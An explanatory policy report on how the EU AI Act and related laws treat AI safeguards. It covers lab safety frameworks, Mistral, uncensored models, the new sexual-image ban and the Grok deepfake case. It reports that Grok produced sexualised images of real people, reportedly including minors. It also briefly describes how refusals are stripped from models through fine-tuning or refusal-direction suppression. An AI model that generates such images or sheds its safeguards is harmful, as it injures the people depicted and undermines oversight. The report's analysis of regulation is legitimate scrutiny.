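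Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, but it should have been more careful than its American rivals if dependence on the home market made developers careful. Supporters of the legal explanation can fairly reply that the institute stopped gathering evidence in June 2026, two months before the AI Office could fine anyone. Mistral Large 3 may also fall below the threshold for the strictest duties. The October release of Mistral Large 4 is therefore a better test. If that model is above the threshold, Mistral should have finished a safety framework and sent the AI Office a report before releasing it.

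The home market probably matters more for ordinary startups. A hospital-software company in Ohio that sells only to American hospitals can ignore EU law, while one in Lyon has to comply from its first sale. But the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so they can't have shaped the Lyon company's habits much, unless it has been preparing for them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and is a likelier influence. In the 2021 survey by Bessen and colleagues, European startups were more likely than American ones to have discarded training data for ethical reasons. This fits the idea that privacy law made them more cautious about data, though the survey can't establish that it did.

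This is the most convincing version of the legal explanation, but it covers privacy and not frontier safety.

### Which came first, the rules or the safety work?

The timing is evidence against crediting the AI Act with frontier safety. The leading labs published their safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, well before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Anthropic published its framework before EU negotiators had agreed on the Act's text.

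Companies could anticipate the AI Act, since the European Parliament had voted in June 2023 to impose duties on developers of foundation models. But other governments were also pressing them, without legislation. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading labs in July 2023, and the British government asked developers to set out their safety policies before its summit that November. Political pressure may well have led companies to adopt their safety frameworks sooner, but most of that pressure could have come from outside the EU.

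A voluntary deadline allows a more direct comparison. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, and xAI published a draft. Mistral, which is based in Paris, had made the same promise but published nothing. Penalties can't explain the difference, because the companies faced none for missing the deadline. Size might explain it, since the American companies had more staff for the job, but xAI was only two years old at the time.

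*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published with Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares the third draft of the Code's safety chapter with what companies already said they did. As the legal deadline approached, researchers from several institutions searched the safety frameworks, model reports and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

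Much of the Code therefore consists of commitments the leading labs had already made. This weakens the complaint that the EU invented impractical demands, and it also means a lab could meet many of the Code's requirements without changing much. However, the study only matched documents. A relevant sentence in a company's framework doesn't show that the company carried out the measure, or did so as thoroughly as the Code requires, and Stelling and colleagues warned against reading their results as a finding of compliance.

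The law did add some things, some of which appear in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the EU Code. By November, after California had passed SB 53, METR had added that law as a source and marked which passages came from each. The new version has a section on reporting the risks of internal use and calls for a full reassessment of the most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. A company that followed the template would be writing one framework for both legal systems. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, days before the law took effect.

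Legal duties also make voluntary work harder to abandon. A lab can no longer simply stop publishing its framework, at least in California. But neither law prevented the leading American labs from weakening their promises to pause dangerous development, because companies may still revise their own frameworks. So far, the law seems better at preserving documentation and reporting than the commitments that would cost companies the most.

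### European firms against the European law

Several of the best-known European companies have spent years trying to narrow or delay the AI Act, which suggests that any caution on their part does not come from embracing regulation.

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were the obvious national champions. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who also owned shares in the company. Arthur Mensch argued publicly that the Act had begun as a product safety law and should go back to regulating uses of AI. On this view, the maker of a recruitment tool should be responsible for how the tool treats applicants, but the developer of the underlying general model should not.

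That position is reasonable because the danger of a model often depends on its use, and a small developer can't test every use in advance. Compliance also has fixed costs, so having to hire two lawyers is a bigger burden for a company with 50 employees than for Google.

However, some dangers come from the model itself. If it can explain how to make a pathogen, a recruitment company that builds on it can't be expected to discover this, and a criminal who downloads it won't follow product rules. The final compromise kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the most powerful models and gave open-source developers an exemption. The three governments therefore got part of what they wanted. A few weeks after member states approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would protect Europe's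 independence from American technology.

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in a letter to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and that companies couldn't prepare for unfinished standards. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August, though the EU did postpone the high-risk rules a year later. About a week after the letter, Mistral was one of the first companies to say it would sign the Code of Practice. Its two positions may be consistent, since a company can object to a law and still prefer a predictable way of obeying it.

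Mistral AI's 2026 white paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, is more moderate. Mistral asks the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act, the GDPR and five other digital laws, use common templates and create a single website for reporting incidents. It also wants clearer thresholds for systemic risk and supervised real-world trials for general-purpose models. Mistral says these changes would preserve the purpose of the rules, and most of them would. For example, letting companies report an incident once instead of three times wouldn't make anyone less safe. The most worrying request is that new rules shouldn't apply until the EU has finished the relevant standards and guidelines. Companies help to write technical standards, so those that dislike a rule could gain by delaying the standards it depends on.

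American AI companies lobby too. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported in September that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry practices, with government oversight, to play a larger part in safety. The American labs tend to ask to help write the rules, while Mistral has more often asked for fewer rules or for delays.

Supporters of the Act reply that clear rules help European companies. The market analysis on DFKI's website predicts that early experience with the law will become a selling point abroad. A more practical argument is that the Act helps companies get information about the models they buy, and most European AI startups buy their models from other companies. A hospital-software company can't inspect OpenAI's training data, but the Act obliges OpenAI to tell it what the model can and can't do. According to Mistral's own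 paper, 27 sets of national rules make it harder to expand from Berlin to Paris than to enter the American market. That is a reason to want a single European law, provided that national authorities apply it in the same way.

The benefit depends on the EU applying the rules on schedule. The deadline for recruitment software has moved from August 2026 to December 2027, so a startup that hired people and tested its software in time for the original date spent the money 16 months earlier than it had to. A competitor that did nothing lost no sales under the Act and has the same new deadline.

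## Does it pay to sell weaker safeguards in the EU?

Companies that ignored the original deadline for the high-risk rules lost nothing by doing so. Others may hope to profit from weak safeguards, because testing costs money and some customers prefer a model that rarely refuses requests. EU law treats such companies very differently depending on what they sell.

| Product | Main EU rule | What it demands of the seller |
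|---|---|---|
| Chatbot advertised as less restricted | Systemic-risk duties, if the model is powerful enough | Reduce severe risks to an acceptable level |
| Open-weight model whose safeguards users can remove | The same duties, with the same condition | The same, allowing for users who remove the safeguards |
| Modified model sold with its safeguards taken out | The Commission's test for when a modifier becomes a provider | Usually none of the model maker's duties |
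| Image tool that makes sexual pictures of real people | A ban in force since 2 December 2026, and criminal law; on the largest platforms, also the Digital Services Act | Don't sell a tool made for this; add adequate safeguards to any other tool that could foreseeably do it |

### Does the AI Act require refusals?

The Act doesn't specifically require a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties for all model makers, which concern documentation, copyright and training data and don't govern what a model may say. Makers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice gives training a model to refuse as one example of how to do so, alongside filtering the training data and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs.

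The Code requires its signatories to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A chatbot doesn't create any of these risks by swearing, mocking politicians or writing erotica for adults. Its maker can advertise it as less restricted and still obey the Act, provided that the chatbot still refuses to help anyone make nerve gas. Some of what companies sell as freedom is only the removal of pointless refusals, which doesn't make anyone less safe.

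A company whose model falls below the systemic-risk threshold can also drop the useful refusals without breaking these rules, unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

An open-weight model needs a different kind of test, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand such attempts, taking into account how the company releases the model. A careful developer would therefore test the model with its refusals removed, as a criminal would use it. If that version is too dangerous, more refusal training won't help much, so the developer has to keep dangerous material out of the training data or keep the weights private.

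### Selling someone else's model without its safeguards

A programmer can remove a model's refusals with little effort, either by training it further on examples of obedient answers or by finding the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and suppressing it. In December 2023, for instance, the developer Eric Hartford released Dolphin, an "uncensored" version of Mistral's Mixtral model, within weeks of the original.

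Such changes fall far short of a third of the original training compute, the Commission's usual test for when a modifier becomes a provider. Suppose the original took 10^25 operations and has 100 billion parameters, and someone removes its refusals by training it on 10 million tokens. By the usual formula, that takes

6 × 100 billion × 10 million = 6 × 10^18 operations

The Commission's threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24, more than 500,000 times as much. Someone could remove the safeguards from a well-guarded model and remain far below the threshold.

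A company that modifies a model may count as its provider even if it stays below the one-third figure. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. Removing the safeguards from a model that can help with bioweapons clearly could affect systemic risk. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it defines by the one-third figure. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the Commission could argue for a stricter reading, but a seller could fairly reply that it had relied on the published number.

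The generous rule exists to protect companies like the hospital-software startup in Lyon, which might train a model on medical notes and shouldn't have to document everything that Mistral or OpenAI did. Even a company whose changes cross the threshold generally has to document only those changes. Unfortunately, the rule gives sellers of uncensored models the same protection.

That seller must still follow the labelling rules if it runs the model as a chatbot. It can also face product liability claims, or prosecution if it knowingly helps a customer commit a crime.

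### The new ban on sexual images

The part of the AI Act that comes closest to requiring refusals is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Digital Omnibus. It prohibits companies from selling AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material.

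Tools intended for these purposes are illegal whatever safeguards they have. A general image generator is illegal if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and its maker hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, list possible measures, including refusal training, cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and pictures, restricting use and detecting abuse. A company can choose among them, but its measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably work. When people report a way around them, the company must respond.

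Releasing a tool as open source doesn't exempt it from the ban, but the ban on general tools covers only results that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification". Retraining a downloaded image model might count as significant, while pasting in a prompt from a web forum surely wouldn't. Installing a small add-on file that somebody else has trained is a harder case. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

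The ban is also narrower than its popular name, the nudification ban, might suggest. It does not cover pictures of a real person partly undressed if they hide the intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini therefore falls outside the ban, though privacy or criminal law may still apply. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise spreading sexually explicit deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

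On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites drew over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. It was too early to judge enforcement, but the prospect of a ban evidently hadn't led most of the operators to close. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading. That may work better than pursuing each site, since anonymous operators can ignore the Commission but still need customers to find their product.

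### Grok

Few large companies have advertised looser limits as openly as xAI. When it announced Grok in November 2023, it said the chatbot would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". In 2025 it added a "spicy" mode for sexual content to its image and video generator. Much of this was legal, since adults may buy erotica and no EU safety rule bans rude chatbots.

The scandal began when users of X, Elon Musk's social network, found that they could ask Grok to alter other people's photos. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, Grok made sexualised images of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors from ordinary pictures posted online. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate the widely quoted total of about three million such images, and the number of victims would be very large even if that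 estimate were far too high.

Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing sexualized deepfakes on 7 January 2026. Two days later, X limited image requests to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office complained that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. In mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, X said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It also promised to block users from generating such pictures in countries where they were illegal.

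The fix was incomplete. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly.

The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item".

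Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it either way. X might object that Grok is a separate service, but if the Commission accepted that argument, any platform could avoid assessing a dangerous feature by treating it as another company's product.

The scandal also suggests that xAI had spent very little on prevention. Vergnolle cites reports of internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Pending lawsuits accuse xAI of leaving out industry-standard safeguards and of training on child sexual abuse material.

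National authorities acted under other laws. In Britain the media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. The British government also brought into force a law making it an offence to create intimate images of adults without their consent. Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry in February under the GDPR, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover. French prosecutors, who can seek criminal penalties, searched X's Paris offices the same month. They came to suspect that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites.

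The Commission hadn't reached a decision on Grok as of 3 December, more than ten months after opening its investigation. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 in a separate transparency case that took nearly two years. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The US government has since said it will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine in court, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports. A decision on Grok could take as long and meet the same resistance.

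The new AI Act ban doesn't apply to what Grok did before 2 December 2026. If Grok did the same thing now, the maximum fine would be 7 per cent of turnover, slightly more than the 6 per cent that *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives for the DSA. The AI Office would handle the case itself because Grok is built into X, though the office would normally start from X's risk assessments under the DSA. Many of the pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the ban wouldn't cover pictures that hid intimate parts and showed no sexual activity. The DSA investigation therefore still matters a great deal.

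### Mistral's releases

Mistral also began with few safeguards. In September 2023 it released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a download link on social media. In the accompanying model card, Mistral wrote that the version trained to follow instructions had no moderation mechanisms, and invited the community to help add some. Arthur Mensch defended this release as deliberate.

That December, Mistral said developers could instruct its next model, Mixtral, to refuse some requests, but that it would otherwise follow any instructions. The lack of safeguards didn't put off investors, who valued the company at about $2 billion the same month. They were probably paying for models that were unusually strong for their size, so the valuation doesn't show that weak safeguards helped. In November 2024 Mistral began selling an optional moderation service.

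The AI Act wasn't yet law in 2023, but it would allow much the same release today. Mistral 7B has 7.3 billion parameters, so it would have reached the threshold for systemic risk only if it had been trained on more than 200 trillion tokens. Mistral would have to provide only the training summary and the copyright policy, and it wouldn't have to train the model to refuse any requests.

Mistral still leaves much of the safety work to the organisations that deploy its models. *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, a page from ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, describes the model card for Mistral Medium 3.5, another open-weight model. ConductAtlas reads the card as making deployers mainly responsible for safety controls suited to their own use, and as setting no minimum standard for those controls. It inferred part of this from the usual form of such cards, so the precise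 division of responsibility may differ.

This arrangement has a sensible purpose, since a children's tutor and a tool for police investigators need different limits, and Mistral can't choose the right ones for both. But the customer may know much less about the model's weaknesses than Mistral does. If Mistral tells a school to add its own safeguards, the school needs to know which ones the model lacks, and Mistral has published few safety tests that would show this.

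Mistral's early releases also did much less visible harm than Grok. People had to download Mistral 7B or find a service that ran it, and it produced only text. Weak safeguards are far more dangerous in an image editor like Grok's, on a site already full of photos of potential victims.

### What is the fine worth?

Suppose a company with €1 billion in annual turnover skips a safety test that the law requires for its model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or €30 million. If the company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of paying the full amount, the expected cost is

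10% × €30 million = €3 million

The 10 per cent probability and the other business figures in this example are invented. Nobody can estimate the true probability until the Commission has imposed some fines.

If the company keeps 40 cents of each extra euro in sales as profit, it needs only €7.5 million in extra sales, or 0.75 per cent of its turnover, to cover the expected fine. If releasing the model early and with fewer limits increases sales by 2 per cent, the company gains €8 million in profit, and a manager who weighed that profit only against the fine would skip the test.

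Besides fining the company, the Commission can restrict or withdraw its model. If a quarter of the company's sales are in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost €100 million in profit, so a 5 per cent chance of losing it has an expected cost of €5 million. Business customers may also leave. A bank that builds a product on the model needs accurate documents from its supplier and would struggle to replace the model quickly if regulators withdrew it. If businesses provide half of the company's sales and 2 per cent of those sales go elsewhere, the company loses €4 million in profit.

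The table compares this company with one whose turnover is €100 million. The smaller company's maximum fine is the fixed €15 million. All other assumptions are the same.

| Expected effect on profit (€ million, illustrative) | Turnover of €1 billion | Turnover of €100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% more sales | +8.0 | +0.8 |
| 10% chance of the maximum fine | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| 5% chance of losing the EU market for a year | −5.0 | −0.5 |
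| Loss of 2% of business sales | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | −4.0 | −1.6 |

Weak safeguards lose money for both companies in this example. The larger company could afford the expected fine, but the possible loss of customers and markets deters it. For the smaller company, the fine alone outweighs the extra profit.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. A large company that sells only to consumers has no business customers to lose, so it would break even, and with 5 per cent more sales it would make a net gain of €12 million. This may be one reason looser limits appeared in a consumer product like Grok, while companies that sell to banks advertise control and compliance. A small company whose whole appeal is that its model refuses nothing might gain 20 per cent in sales, which would add €8 million in profit, far more than its expected losses.

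Slow enforcement also makes breaking the rules more profitable. If the Commission takes two years to order a change, the larger company gains its €8 million twice. The Omnibus partly addresses this for products that the AI Office supervises, such as ChatGPT. If a company disobeys a binding order, the office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the company with €1 billion in turnover, that is up to about €137,000 a day, or €50 million a year. A company would therefore risk much more by ignoring an order than by waiting to see whether one comes.

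Fines may be well below the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. But the example leaves out lawsuits and other countries' laws, which can cost more than the AI Act. xAI's owner, SpaceX, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its filing to sell shares, according to Clubic. If the whole amount fell due, Grok would need more than €1.1 billion in extra sales to pay for it, at a profit of 40 cents per euro of sales.

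All of this applies only if the weaker safeguards break a rule. If a company's model is below the threshold for systemic risk and the company simply trains it to refuse less, the chance of a fine under these rules is close to zero. The company then has to weigh only its customers' reactions and the risk of lawsuits.

### The rules for smaller companies

The AI Act sets lower maximum fines for smaller companies. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that, under the rules that began in December, small and medium-sized enterprises pay at most the percentage or the fixed amount, whichever is lower. Slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, get the same limit for failing to mark AI-made content, but not for breaking the ban on sexual images.

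A company with €100 million in turnover and fewer than 750 employees would usually be a small mid-cap. A separate article of the Act covers fines on the makers of general-purpose models. That article has no discount for small companies, and the Omnibus didn't add one.

| Maximum fine for | Turnover of €1 billion | Small mid-cap, €100 million | Small company, €10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglecting a model maker's duties | €30 million | €15 million | €15 million |
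| Failing to mark AI-made content | €30 million | €3 million | €300,000 |
| Selling a banned sexual-image tool | €70 million | €35 million | €700,000 |

In theory, a startup with €10 million in turnover could be fined €15 million, one and a half times its annual sales, for failing to document a model, but no more than 7 per cent of its sales for selling a tool that undresses people in images. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is very unlikely to demand the full €15 million. The low maximum for the image tool is the bigger problem. An operator with €2 million in sales could be fined at most €140,000, and a 10 per cent chance of that fine is an expected cost of €14,000. Prosecution, or removal from app stores and search results, would deter the operator much more.

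A large group faces the opposite incentive. The Act applies the percentage to the turnover of the whole "undertaking", a term that in EU competition law can include a parent company. If the courts read the Act the same way, a group with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.4 billion for one banned image feature, even if the feature earned almost nothing. SpaceX therefore has more reason to worry about Grok than an independent xAI would have had.

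### Staying below the threshold

A developer can avoid the heaviest duties by training its model with fewer than 10^25 operations. This is legal, and it may be good for safety if it discourages companies from building more powerful models than they need. But it means giving up some capability, which is a poor strategy for a company like Mistral that wants to catch up with the leaders. The Commission could still impose those duties by designating the smaller model as a systemic risk.

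A provider whose model is above the threshold can't delay its duties by arguing that the model is an exception. According to the European Commission, the duties end only when the provider learns that the Commission has accepted the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

### Passing the duties on

A developer keeps its own legal duties even if it makes customers responsible for safety in its model card. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that when one company builds a product on another's model, the model's developer normally keeps the duties for the model, while the builder is responsible for the finished product. If Mistral Large 4 poses systemic risk, Mistral has to assess that risk regardless of what it writes in its model cards or contracts. Mistral has few duties for a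 less powerful open-weight model.

Prohibiting a use can make more difference when the use is high-risk. Suppose a company sells a general office assistant and a customer turns it into software for ranking job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the customer will become the provider of a high-risk system, and the original company will normally have to give the customer documents, warnings about known faults and technical access. The original company avoids this duty if it clearly stated that its assistant must not be turned into a high-risk system.

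The exception is fair to a company that never meant its product for recruitment. But it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to add the sentence even when the company expects some customers to ignore it. Those customers would then have to prove that a system is safe without the information they need. A recruitment startup should therefore read the supplier's terms before it builds anything.

### Withholding products from the EU

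American companies can also sell elsewhere first. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in the EU or the UK, which it added at the end of February 2025. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features from the EU, citing competition law, and brought most of them to European iPhones the following spring. Both delays lasted months, and nobody has shown that weak safeguards were the reason.

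Meta went further with its open-weight models. Its terms for Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025 barred people and companies based in the EU from using the models that handle images. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with them.

In the example above, withdrawing from the EU would cost the larger company €100 million a year in profit, to avoid expected losses of €8 million from fines and lost access to the market. Withdrawal would make sense only for a company with very few European customers, which helps explain why companies tend to delay single products or features instead. X's promise to block certain images only where they are illegal costs even less, because X keeps its European customers and removes only the feature most likely to lead to a fine.

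Withholding a model from the EU can also shift legal responsibility for it to European companies. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and a startup there builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat the startup as the model's provider. The startup would then have to document a model it didn't train and, if the model is powerful enough, assess its systemic risks. Meta's terms might not count as a clear exclusion, because they allow Europeans to use finished products that contain its models. A startup that wrongly assumes Meta is still the provider could be fined up to €15 million.
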